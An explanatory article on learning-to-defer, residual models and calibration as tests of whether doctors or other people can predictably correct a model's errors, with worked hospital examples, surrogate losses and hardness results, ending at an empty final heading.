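# Learning-to-defer and residual models as tests for exploitable AI error

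## What it means for a person to be able to exploit a model's errors

A predictive model estimates an outcome from facts about a case. People who work alongside such a model often believe they can tell when it is wrong, and machine learning offers two ways to check that belief against data. In learning to defer, an algorithm learns from past cases when to hand a decision from the model to a person. In residual modelling, a second model learns to predict the errors of the first. Researchers developed both methods to build better combined systems, but either can also test the original model. If the combination beats the model alone on new cases, some of the model's error was predictable. It is harder to tell whether a failed attempt shows that the person cannot exploit the model's errors.

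When a patient arrives at an emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, a doctor must decide whether to admit them. The Glasgow-Blatchford score combines nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether they have fainted, into a whole number from 0 to 23, and guidelines treat a patient who scores 0 or 1 as safe to send home. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) points out that the score does not include them and the patient's electronic record may not mention them. But a doctor can ask, and if a patient with a low score takes blood thinners, the doctor has reason to think the score is too low, not just that it may be wrong. The score is simple arithmetic, but the same situation arises with any model whose inputs leave out something a person can see.

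### Efficiency relative to a person

A model whose errors a person could not exploit would have what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls epistemic efficiency. His Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a model as efficient relative to a particular person in a particular domain if that person cannot predict the direction of its errors. The definition does not require accuracy. A superintelligent machine asked for the number of hydrogen atoms in a star would not get the count exactly right, but nobody should expect beforehand that its answer will be 10% too high, because the machine could follow any reasoning that led a human to expect this and correct its answer.

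Short-term prices in heavily traded markets are the closest everyday example of errors that most people can't exploit. Share prices are often wrong, in the sense that they jump or collapse when news arrives, but an ordinary investor can't reliably predict which way they will move. According to Arbital, anyone who believes they can repeatedly predict 10% moves in the share prices of large American companies over a month is mistaken. An investor may know that a share price will swing next week because a court ruling is due, and still have no idea whether to buy or sell. The same price may be efficient relative to that investor but inefficient relative to a company lawyer who has seen the ruling.

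The hospital case is more like the company lawyer example than the star example. The argument about the star is that a superintelligence can think whatever a human can. The doctor's advantage over the score comes instead from knowing whether a patient takes blood thinners, which isn't one of the score's nine inputs and can't be reliably inferred from them. So a model can make perfect use of its inputs and still not be efficient relative to a person who has information it lacks.

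### The condition in symbols

Write Y for the outcome, X for the model's inputs and f(X) for the model's answer. The residual is the model's error on a case, Y − f(X), which is positive when the answer was too low and negative when it was too high. Let V stand for the features the person can see, with the model's answer counted among them, and H for the person's own answer. Anything the person knows about a case that is not in X is side information. Efficiency is then the condition

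E[Y − f(X) | V] = 0

for every value of V. In words: among cases that look the same to the person, the model's errors average out to zero.

Economists define market efficiency in almost the same way. In *A Critique of the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Berk (2008) gives Eugene Fama's 1970 version, in which the gap between a share's actual and expected return averages zero given the available information. Market efficiency is harder to test because the expected return, unlike the model's output f(X), can't be observed, so every test has to assume a theory of it.

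The condition is stricter than Yudkowsky's definition because it concerns the best possible use of V, and a person may see everything relevant but fail to put it together. Berk similarly objects that the market hypothesis leaves out differences in people's ability to process the same information. The person cannot predict the direction of the model's errors if the condition holds, but when it fails, someone with the same view of the case could, though perhaps only with a computer's help.

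For a person who sees only the model's answer, the condition becomes E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), which is the standard definition of perfect calibration, as in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025). A weather service is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which it gave a 70% chance. Calibration is the weakest form of efficiency, and it can be checked by comparing forecasts with frequencies, without human judgement. It also limits what anyone can gain by adjusting the model's answers without looking at the cases. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that no sufficiently gradual adjustment of this kind lowers the mean squared error by more than twice a measure called the smooth calibration error. But a calibrated model can still be badly wrong about recognisable groups of people, so long as the errors cancel among cases with the same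 answer.

### How large the gain can be

Suppose the person has a correction to offer, a rule g(V) whose value they add to the model's answer. Measure error by squaring the gap between answer and outcome and averaging over cases. Write m(V) for E[Y − f(X) | V], the average residual among cases that look alike to the person. The error after correction splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X) − g(V))²] = E[Var(Y − f(X) | V)] + E[(m(V) − g(V))²]

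The variance term is the scatter of residuals among cases with the same V, which no rule based on V can reduce. The other term measures how far the correction g is from the ideal correction m. There is no cross term because deviations from the group average cancel within each group of cases with the same V. The second term equals E[m(V)²] with no correction (g = 0) and zero with the ideal correction (g = m). The largest gain that V permits is therefore E[m(V)²], the mean of the squared conditional expectation of the residual, and efficiency is equivalent to a largest gain of zero. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to work out how much of an expert's error a correction could remove.

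In a hypothetical example, a calibrated version of the bleeding score gives a group of patients a 30% chance of an adverse outcome. One in five takes blood thinners, and half of those have an adverse outcome, compared with a quarter of the others. The overall rate is 30%, so the score passes a calibration check. But m(V) is +0.20 for the patients on blood thinners and −0.05 for the rest, and the mean of the squares is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.01. The model's mean squared error on the group is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a doctor who made perfect use of knowing who takes blood thinners would reduce it to 0.20. That is a reduction of less than 5%, even though the score is off by twenty percentage points for a fifth of the patients, an error any of them would want corrected. Because the gain is proportional to the square of the bias, a bias half as large yields a quarter of the gain, so small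 predictable errors soon become very hard to detect this way.

The identity also covers people who get the correction wrong. Their gain is E[m(V)²] − E[(m(V) − g(V))²], which can be negative. A doctor who spots a real bias but adjusts for it by more than twice the right amount does worse than if she had left the model's predictions unchanged.

### Unreliability, direction and the right answer

People who say they know where a model goes wrong can mean different things. They may be able to identify a kind of case that the model often gets wrong, or know which way it errs, or know the right answer.

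A person who can identify the cases a model predicts badly may still be unable to improve its predictions. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and it always predicts five for patients with a certain condition. Half of these patients go home after one day and half stay for nine. A doctor who knows this can predict that the error will be four days, but not its direction, and so cannot improve the prediction. Adding a day, for example, would raise the mean squared error from 16 to 17. The model is therefore efficient relative to this doctor, even though it predicts poorly for these patients. The doctor's knowledge is a good reason to order another test or ask a colleague who can tell the two groups apart, but any gain then comes from the test or the colleague.

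With yes-or-no outcomes, knowing how far a model's error exceeds its expected level usually shows which way to correct the forecast. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a forecast of probability p implies an expected squared error of p(1 − p). If the true probability is q, the actual expected error exceeds this by (q − p)(1 − 2p). Suppose a model's 10% forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.17 instead of the implied 0.09. Solving for q gives 20%, so the forecasts should be raised. The exception is a forecast of one half, whose squared error is always a quarter. If a model forecasts one half for every patient, its error is perfectly predictable but doesn't show whether the forecast should be raised or lowered, even if nine in ten patients do badly.

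A person can improve on a model's predictions by knowing only the direction of its errors. Montreuil and colleagues describe a weather model that follows day-to-day changes in temperature but consistently forecasts too high. Someone who has noticed this bias can subtract the usual excess without being able to forecast tomorrow's temperature themselves. Knowing the right answer is the most demanding of these abilities, though the person's answer only has to be closer than the model's. If H has a lower mean squared error than f(X) on some group of cases the person can recognise, then replacing f(X) with H is itself a successful correction, and by the identity, the direction of the model's error was predictable once H was known.

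### Why a less accurate person can still correct the model

A person can exploit a model's errors without being the better forecaster overall. Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals. Doctors' decisions to admit or discharge matched what the patients turned out to need 55% of the time, while a rule that admits everyone with a risk score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. Comparing accuracy alone puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because they admitted 86% of patients and so caught 99% of those who went on to do badly, against 73% for the rule. But even a more cautious rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 would have been 60% accurate and caught 98%. The study still found strong evidence that the doctors' decisions carried information missing from the score's nine inputs.

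A simplified form of an example from the same paper shows how this can happen. The outcome is the sum of two quantities, Y = X + U. The model receives only X, and answers X. The person sees both X and U but reports only the sum of their signs, counting +1 for a positive quantity and −1 for a negative one. Let X be 10 or −10 and let U be 1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. The model is always off by 1 and the person is always off by 9. But when the model answers 10, the truth is 11 if the person answers 2, and 9 if the person answers 0. The person's answer is much less accurate than the model's, yet it can be used to remove all of the model's error if it is combined with the model's answer instead of replacing it.

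### Two tests

Learning to defer replaces the model's answer with the person's in some cases. A deferral rule uses X to select which of the two will answer, and an algorithm learns the rule from past cases that record the model's answer, the person's answer and the outcome. Researchers then compare the combined system with the model alone. In the hospital, deferral yields a gain if the score's inputs can identify patients for whom the doctors' own judgement is better than the score. In the example with X and U, deferral yields no gain because the person is worse than the model everywhere, even though all of the model's error is exploitable.

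A residual model uses what the person sees to predict the original model's error. Researchers leave the original model fixed, compute Y − f(X) for each past case, train a second model to predict that number from V, and add its prediction to the original answer. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) has the same set-up, with a fixed predictor and a residual left to learn. The second model serves as g(V), and a perfect one would achieve the full gain E[m(V)²]. If V includes the person's own answer, the second model would immediately find the pattern in the example with X and U. But V can include only recorded information. If a doctor asks about blood thinners and doesn't record the reply, the residual model can use that reply only through its influence on the doctor's decision.

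For either test, researchers must train the algorithm on one set of cases and measure the gain on a separate set, called held-out data. Without this split, both tests would show exploitable error almost everywhere. A residual model with fifty adjustable numbers can usually reproduce fifty past residuals exactly, even if they are pure chance, and the combined system would look perfect on those fifty cases. On a new case, its correction would more likely do harm than good. The held-out cases must also be new to the original model, because its errors on its own training data are often misleadingly small. Results on held-out cases are a guide to future performance only while new patients resemble old ones, so a hospital that changes its admissions policy or updates the model has to collect fresh cases and run the test again.

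## How a deferral rule decides who should answer

Deferral grew out of the reject option, which allows a classifier to decline to answer. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published the best rule for when to decline. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should decline when 1 − p is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a yes-or-no example with c = 0.2. The classifier answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines. The exact probability doesn't matter, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to yes. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the option is useful only if the penalty for declining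 is greater than for a right answer and less than for a wrong one. With two possible answers, it must also be less than one half, since the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every declined case, as though whoever takes over were equally good at all of them. But a doctor who takes over difficult patients also finds some harder than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the next decision-maker's answer, and called the method learning to defer. The paper gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would have the model decline these cases, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patients are better off with the model's answer. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over even cases it is fairly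 sure about.

Madras and colleagues also prove that Chow's older rule is a special case of the new one. If the doctor's expected loss is the same number α on every case, and each referral adds a penalty γ, then the expected loss from passing a case on is always α + γ, which replaces Chow's c. For example, if the doctor is wrong about a fifth of patients of every kind and γ is zero, the result is Chow's rule with c = 0.2.

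The researchers had no suitable records of real decision-makers, so they trained a second model to simulate them. In one experiment, the main model used facts such as age, sex and criminal record to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The simulated judge also received data showing that some defendants had reoffended violently, which revealed the answer for that group. The researchers then flipped about 30% of the judge's answers on younger-than-average defendants, which left the judge less accurate overall than the model. The best combination still beat both on held-out cases, because the deferral rule sent more of the older defendants to the judge. This was a favourable test, since the judge's weakness depended on age and age was among the model's inputs.

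### The deferral loss and the best rule

Let r(X) be 0 when the deferral rule picks the model and 1 when it picks the person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, score the combined system by how often its final answer is wrong:

L(r) = P(r(X) = 0 and f(X) ≠ Y) + P(r(X) = 1 and H ≠ Y)

This is the deferral loss. A rule can treat each value of X separately, so the best rule simply makes the better choice at each one. It defers at x when the person is more likely than the model to be right there:

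P(H = Y | X = x) > P(f(X) = Y | X = x)

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that the same kind of rule is best for any fixed model and any way of measuring loss. The rule then compares the model's expected loss with the person's.

The size of the gain follows in two steps. Let a(x) be the person's advantage at x, meaning the left side of the inequality minus the right side. Wherever the rule keeps the model's answer, nothing changes, and wherever it defers, accuracy changes by a(x). The improvement over the model alone is therefore E[r(X) a(X)]. Deferring where a(x) is positive adds to this average and deferring where it is negative subtracts from it, so the largest gain any rule can achieve is

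E[max(a(X), 0)]

which is the person's advantage averaged over all cases, with zero in place of every negative value.

In a hypothetical hospital, patients fall into three groups that can be distinguished using the model's inputs. For half the patients, the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%. For another 30%, the model is right 70% of the time and the doctor 75%, and for the remaining 20%, the model is right 60% of the time and the doctor 80%. Although the doctor is less accurate overall (73.5%, compared with 78% for the model), the rule defers to the doctor on the two smaller groups. This adds 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.055 to the model's accuracy, bringing the system to 83.5%.

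In these formulas, H has to be one person's answer. Hospitals often have several doctors' opinions on file for a case, but Okati and colleagues show that averaging them biases the loss. If three doctors predict that a patient will stay for 3, 5 and 7 days and the patient stays for 5, their average is exactly right, but a doctor picked at random has a mean squared error of 8/3. A test that used the average could show a gain over the model even if no single doctor on duty would achieve that gain.

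### When asking has a price

People's time is limited, and most versions of the method allow for it. The simplest way is to add a penalty c to the loss for each question sent to the person. With c = 0.1, ten questions add as much to the loss as one mistake. The best rule then defers only where the person's advantage is at least c (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*). In the hospital example, a penalty of 0.1 rules out the middle group, where the doctor's advantage is 0.05. Accuracy rises by 4 points instead of 5.5, and the penalties offset 2 of those 4 points.

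The alternative is a cap on the share of cases that go to the person. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, write the cap as P(r(X) = 1) ≤ β. Okati and colleagues prove that the best rule under a cap still compares the advantage with a threshold. If the cases with a positive advantage fit under the cap, the threshold stays at zero. Otherwise, the threshold rises until only the permitted share of cases is above it, so the person gets the cases where they help most. A hospital whose doctors can see only one patient in five would send them the group with the 20-point advantage, for an overall gain of 4 points.

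Neither version allows for the effect of workload on the person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's accuracy vary with the number of cases they have already handled, following fatigue curves from psychology, so its rule depends on workload as well as the case. Workload also affects any test that relies on old records. If the doctors in the records were seeing every patient, they may have been more tired, and less accurate, than doctors who see only one in five. They may also have been in better practice.

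Charges and caps make sense for a system a hospital intends to use, but they can keep a test from detecting exploitable error. With a charge of 0.25, the best rule in the hospital example never defers, even though deferring could gain 5.5 points. Someone testing for exploitable error should set the charge to zero, remove the cap, and decide later whether the gain is worth the doctors' time.

### What a rule that depends only on X can miss

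A deferral rule is applied before the person has looked at the case, so it can use only X. Mozannar and Sontag say the hard part is deciding when to defer to someone with side information without having that information. Mozannar and colleagues build the same restriction into their data, which record the person's answer on each past case but not what the person saw. The probability that the person is right, P(H = Y | X = x), is therefore an average over everything the person might notice about cases with inputs x. If doctors are excellent when a patient mentions blood thinners and mediocre otherwise, and X doesn't show which patients mention them, the rule can use only the doctors' average accuracy across both groups.

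A deferral test therefore measures whether the person does better than the model on some recognisable kind of case, not whether the person has knowledge that the model lacks. A person with no side information can pass if the model uses its inputs poorly on some group of cases. Having valuable side information does not guarantee a pass, as the example with X and U shows.

Suppose the model cannot tell 100 cases apart and answers yes to all of them, and yes is correct in 70. A person looks at each case and replies "surely no", "probably no" or "yes". The counts below are long-run proportions, so luck plays no part.

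| Person's reply | Cases | Truly yes | Truly no | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely no | 12 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Probably no | 38 | 28 | 10 | 28 | 10 |
| Yes | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 60 |

The model is right 70 times and the person 60 times. Since all the cases have the same X, the rule must defer on all of them or treat them as interchangeable. The person's advantage is −0.10, so the best rule never defers and its gain is zero. But keeping the model's answer except when the person said "surely no" would give 78 right answers, 10 on those 12 cases and 68 on the other 88.

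The same is true of probability forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared error of a forecast probability, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 0.70 for every case scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. Someone who knew how often the outcome is yes after each reply would forecast 2/12, or about 0.17, after "surely no", about 0.74 after "probably no" and 0.80 after "yes". Those forecasts score about 0.170. The drop of 0.040 is E[m(V)²], the largest gain possible from using the person's replies, and about 0.034 of it comes from the 12 cases marked "surely no".

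Deferral misses all of this because it discards the person's confidence. The person gets 8 more right than the model on the "surely no" cases and 18 fewer right on the "probably no" cases. Adopting the person's answer turns both replies into a plain no, so deferral can't gain the 8 without losing the 18. Other methods would be hurt in the same way if they had only the person's yes or no. Of the 50 cases where this person says either kind of no, 30 are truly yes, so the best answer after a plain no is still yes, and accuracy stays at 70. The Brier score would fall only to 0.200.

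Deferral still wouldn't help if the system asked the person for a number and adopted it unchanged. Suppose the person puts the chance of yes at 5% when saying "surely no", 30% when saying "probably no" and 90% when saying "yes". These forecasts score about 0.250, worse than the model's 0.210, mainly because the answer is in fact yes about three times in four when the person says "probably no". Achieving the gain requires learning from past cases how often the answer is yes after each of the person's responses.

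### Why the model has to stay fixed

The formulas above leave the model as it is and choose only the rule. Much of the research on deferral instead trains the model and the rule together, to build the best possible team. Mozannar and Sontag use a toy example to explain why. The data contain a majority group, which the person classifies perfectly, and a minority group. The model can only separate yes from no with a straight line. A line fitted to everyone is likely to suit neither group, because no line separates the answers in the majority. But if a rule sends the majority to the person, the line only has to fit the minority, which it can do well. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much a team can gain from training a model to cover the person's weaknesses instead of minimising its average error.

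Okati and colleagues identify when the original model stops being the best one for the team. Each case pulls the model's settings in some direction, and ordinary training settles where these pulls cancel out. If the cases handed to the person had a combined pull other than zero, removing them leaves the remaining pulls unbalanced, and a retrained model would serve the team better. Their algorithm alternates between training the model on the cases it keeps and recalculating which cases the person should take.

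Joint training may therefore produce a gain even when the person cannot improve on the original model. Suppose half of a hospital's patients stay for 2 days and half for 8, and a crude model has to predict the same number for everyone. Its best prediction is 5, with a mean squared error of 9 on each group. A doctor's predictions have a mean squared error of 16 on the short-stay patients and 9 on the long-stay patients. The doctor is no better than the model on either group, so deferral yields no gain while the model stays fixed. With joint training, the doctor takes the long-stay patients and the model learns to predict 2 for the rest. The combined system's mean squared error is then half of 9, or 4.5.

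This large gain over the original model is misleading because it comes from letting the model specialise. A model with two adjustable numbers would have predicted both groups perfectly without a doctor. Using the retrained model as the baseline is even more misleading. Alone, it would predict 2 days for everyone and have an error of 18, so the doctor would seem to have removed three quarters of the error. A test of a given model has to use that model, unchanged, both inside the combined system and as the baseline.

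Methods that meet this condition are now common for practical reasons. Soen and colleagues note that retraining a large modern model can be prohibitively expensive, so they learn only the deferral rule, an approach researchers call post-hoc or two-stage deferral. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also keeps its language model fixed. It estimates the model's accuracy on different cases from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some of them.

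### Using the person's answer as an input

The remedy for the 100-case example is to treat the person's reply as evidence for a second model. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) was an early step towards this. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) develops it into a general method called learning to ask. A rule that depends only on X decides whether to consult the person. If the person is consulted, the second model receives both X and the reply and gives the final answer. Deferral is the special case in which the second model repeats the reply.

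Pugnana and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question that has four possible answers. The right answer depends on two yes-or-no facts. The model is given one, and the person knows the other. If each guesses the missing fact by tossing a coin, each is right half the time on every kind of case, so no deferral rule can be right more than half the time. Even a rule that could pick, in hindsight, whichever of the two was right would succeed only three times in four, because both guess wrong a quarter of the time. A second model that receives both facts is always right.

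The rule for asking has the same form as the rule for deferring, except that it compares the original model with the second model. In the 100-case example, the second model would answer no after "surely no" and yes otherwise, which gives it an advantage of 0.08. Nobody can know beforehand which 12 cases will draw a "surely no", so the rule is to ask the person about all 100 cases if asking carries no penalty, and about none if each question counts as more than 0.08 of a mistake.

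An experiment on chest X-rays by Pugnana and colleagues provides some evidence that the form of the reply matters. They used about 4,400 images, each read by at least three physicians. When the second model received a single healthy-or-not verdict simulated from the physicians' readings, asking did about as well as deferring, and neither did much better than the simulated expert. When the second model instead received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral, with the largest improvement when the system asked about nine images in ten. But that share contains more information than one physician's confidence, so the result doesn't show how much a single physician could add by saying how sure they are. The researchers also adjusted the image model during training, so the results don't test a fixed model.

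When answers are numerical, a system can remove a steady bias from a person's answers, just as a person can from a model's forecasts. If a forecaster is always 3 degrees too high, plus random scatter with variance 1, the mean squared error is 10. Ordinary deferral would never prefer this forecaster to a model with an error of 4, but subtracting 3 from each forecast reduces the error to 1. Montreuil and colleagues study how to learn such corrections when each answer carries a fee. Before seeing an answer, their system chooses an expert and fixes a rule for correcting the answer based on its difference from the model's. Early corrections are poor, which makes a useful expert seem not worth the fee, and a system that stops asking then gets no more answers to learn from. Their method therefore explicitly allows for corrections that are still being learned. On four test datasets, its total cost,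 counting errors and fees, was lower than that of seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the rule chooses both an expert and an extra source of information for that expert, such as a retrieved document, without access to the source's contents. The best policy picks the combination with the lowest total of expected errors and fees, and it can also choose an expert with no extra information. An expert who does badly unaided can therefore be the best choice. Suppose a doctor is wrong 30% of the time alone but 10% of the time with a laboratory result that carries a fee of 0.05. The total for the doctor with the result is 0.15, which beats a model that is wrong 20% of the time. Such a gain shows that a doctor with the laboratory result can improve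 on the model, but not whether the doctor could do so without it. The hospital would also need to check whether giving the same result to a model would have worked as well.

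## How deferral rules are trained, and how training can miss a real advantage

The best deferral rule compares the person's chance of being right with the model's at each value of X, but nobody knows those chances. An algorithm has to learn a rule from records of past cases, and it can settle on a poor one even when a good one exists. A test would then show no gain even though the person is better than the model on some kind of case.

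Most machine learning algorithms train in small steps. At each step, they calculate how the loss would change if each adjustable number changed slightly, then move the numbers in the direction that reduces it. This doesn't work for the deferral loss, because it counts mistakes. Suppose a rule defers on patients over 60. Moving the cut-off to 60.01 will probably reassign nobody, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction would reduce mistakes. When a larger move reassigns a patient, the count jumps. Algorithms therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the error rate. Whether minimising it also leads to few mistakes depends on the surrogate and on the kinds of rule the algorithm can choose from.

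### Comparing two estimates

The simplest method, which Maithra Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no special loss. As Mozannar and Sontag describe it, one model is trained to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the person will be right. The system defers to the person wherever the person's estimated chance of being right is higher than the first model's confidence in its answer. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying this method first because it often performs well. Its main drawback is that the first model learns without regard to the person's strengths, but this doesn't matter when testing a fixed model.

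The estimates can still be wrong. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on a group of patients but is right about only 70% of them, while the person is right about 80%. A rule that relies on the model's stated confidence never defers to the person on this group, so it misses a ten-point advantage. Researchers can replace the stated confidence with an estimate fitted to how often the model was right in past cases. The estimate of the model's or the person's accuracy can also be too crude, for instance if it combines a small group where the person excels with a large one where they do badly.

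### What each surrogate rewards

The cross-entropy surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag treats deferring as one more possible answer. The system computes a score for each answer and a score for deferring, and picks the highest. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives shares q that add up to 1. The loss on one case is

L_CE = −log q(Y) − 1[H = Y] · log q(defer)

where 1[H = Y] is 1 if the person is right and 0 otherwise. When the person is wrong, only −log q(Y) remains. This is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it rewards a large share for the correct answer. When the person is right, the loss rewards a large share for the correct answer and also a large share for deferring, although the two compete.

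With unlimited data and completely flexible scores, minimizing the loss gives the correct deferral rule. Let p be the person's chance of being right at x. On average, the loss weights the logarithm of each answer's share by that answer's probability, and the logarithm of the deferring share by p. The weights add up to 1 + p, and the loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to them. If yes has probability 0.7, no has 0.3 and the person is right with probability 0.8, the shares are 0.7/1.8, 0.3/1.8 and 0.8/1.8, or about 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. Deferring gets the largest share exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the most probable answer is.

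These shares are awkward to turn back into probabilities. Recovering p means computing q(defer)/(1 − q(defer)), so an imperfectly trained system with a deferring share of 0.6 would put the person's chance of being right at 150%. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick avoided this in 2022 with the one-versus-all surrogate, which treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no question and adds another about whether the person will be right. The loss rewards a higher deferring score when the person is right and a lower one when the person is wrong, whatever the other scores are. But Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the surrogate also estimates each answer's probability separately, so those probabilities need not add up to 1.

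Mozannar and colleagues proposed RealizableSurrogate, which puts both shares inside one logarithm:

L_RS = −2 log( q(Y) + 1[H = Y] · q(defer) )

When the person is wrong, this loss is twice the usual one and rewards only the correct answer. When the person is right, it treats the correct answer and deferring equally, and penalises only the share that goes to wrong answers. The table compares the two losses for a question with two possible answers, using natural logarithms.

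| Person | Share for right answer | Share for wrong answer | Share for deferring | Cross-entropy | RealizableSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1% | 1% | 98% | 4.63 | 0.02 |
| Right | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Right | 98% | 1% | 1% | 4.63 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | 1% | 1% | 98% | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| Wrong | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

When the person is right, the cross-entropy surrogate penalises a system for deferring confidently and favours one that hedges between deferring and answering. Joint training therefore keeps fitting the model to cases the person will handle, whereas RealizableSurrogate doesn't require the model to fit them. However, RealizableSurrogate isn't convex, so it can have several low points, and training in small steps may lead to one that isn't the lowest.

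### Two guarantees

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the deferral loss. The cross-entropy and one-versus-all surrogates are both consistent. Realizable consistency applies to the class of models and deferral rules that the algorithm actually searches. It requires that if some model and rule in that class together make no mistakes, minimising the surrogate within the class produces a pair that makes none. Mozannar and colleagues prove that RealizableSurrogate has this property for linear models and many neural networks, and that the cross-entropy surrogate does not. A likely reason is that, as the table shows, making a perfect system more certain of its choices increases its cross-entropy loss on every case it hands to the person.

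Consistency assumes training over all possible functions, which nobody does, so it does little to keep a test from missing a real advantage. With few records, researchers often use a linear rule, which defers when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a cut-off. In a hypothetical test of a fixed model on 1,000 patients, the rule can use only age. The model and the doctor are both right about 890 patients, and exactly one of them is right about each of the other 110.

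| Age | Only the doctor right | Only the model right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 60 |

The best possible rule defers on the patients aged 30 and 70 and gets 20 more answers right. A linear rule can defer only on one side of a cut-off, so it can gain at most 10 right answers, for example by deferring on everyone under 40.

The linear rule computes a score s = b + w × age and defers when s is positive. Training it with a standard surrogate means minimizing a loss of log(1 + e^(−s)) for each patient only the doctor gets right and log(1 + e^s) for each patient only the model gets right. If s could be chosen separately for each age, the lowest loss would be at s = log(20/10) for ages 30 and 70 and s = log(10/40) for age 50, which gives the best possible rule. But a linear score cannot be high at 30 and 70 and low at 50. The average age is 50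 in both columns, so any nonzero w increases the loss. The best linear score is therefore log(50/60), or about −0.18, at every age. The trained rule never defers, so the test shows no gain.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove that this loss is consistent and realizable-consistent when the choice is between a fixed model and one other expert. Neither guarantee helps here, because consistency requires a search over all functions and realizable consistency requires a linear rule that makes no mistakes. Even the best possible rule makes mistakes on 30 of these patients. Trying every cut-off would have found the gain of 10, and adding the square of age as an input would let the rule treat the young and the old alike.

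### The hardness of joint training

A better surrogate can't remove the difficulty entirely. Mozannar and colleagues study yes-or-no outcomes with a linear model and a linear deferral rule, each of which divides the cases with a flat boundary (a straight line if there are two inputs). They prove that, for any fixed ε above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a model and rule of this kind with an error of at most 1/2 − ε, even when some such pair makes no mistakes, unless NP = RP. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data. RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve, and few computer scientists expect it to contain all of NP. Answering yes to every case or no to every case, whichever is right more often, already gives an error of at most one half. Without deferral, linear programming quickly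 finds a linear model that makes no mistakes whenever one exists.

The proof relies on a problem that Khot and Saket showed to be hard in 2011. Each point is labelled yes if it lies in both of two halfspaces, A and B, and no otherwise. The task is to find two such halfspaces from the labelled points. The proof turns this into a deferral problem by adding a person who always answers no. The model answers yes inside A and no outside it, and the rule defers to the person on every point outside B. The person is right about all the deferred points, since none of them lies in both halfspaces. The model is right about the rest, because a point inside B is labelled yes exactly when it is also in A. If the model and the rule use any other pair of halfspaces, the combined system makes the same mistakes as labelling points by the intersection of that pair. A fast algorithm for deferral would therefore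 also solve Khot and Saket's problem.

The person in this proof knows nothing about the cases. Deferring helps only because the rule adds a second boundary to the linear model's one. The problem is hard because the algorithm has to choose both boundaries at once, and the best place for each depends on the other.

### What remains when the model is fixed

Once the model is fixed, training only has to find the rule's boundary. Cases where the model and the person are both right or both wrong no longer matter, because the rule cannot change the result. In the remaining cases, the rule should defer if the person is right and keep the model's answer if the model is right. If a linear rule can separate these two kinds of case perfectly, linear programming will find one quickly. Charusaie and colleagues note more generally that training in stages turns each stage into a classification problem, for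 which powerful tools already exist.

Perfect separation is unlikely with real patients, and noise makes even one boundary hard to find. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2009 that even if some halfspace classifies 99% of the points correctly, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one that classifies 51% correctly, unless P = NP. Mozannar and colleagues use this hardness result to extend their theorem to noisy data. The hardness result also applies when the model is fixed, because if the model always answers yes and the person always answers no, choosing a linear deferral rule is the same as choosing a halfspace to classify the points.

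Such theorems describe the worst case over any arrangement of the data and any number of inputs. Real records may be much easier. With one input, for example, an algorithm can try every cut-off. The theorems also apply only to algorithms that must return linear boundaries, so a decision tree or a neural network might find an advantage that a linear rule misses.

### Exact search and a test on artificial data

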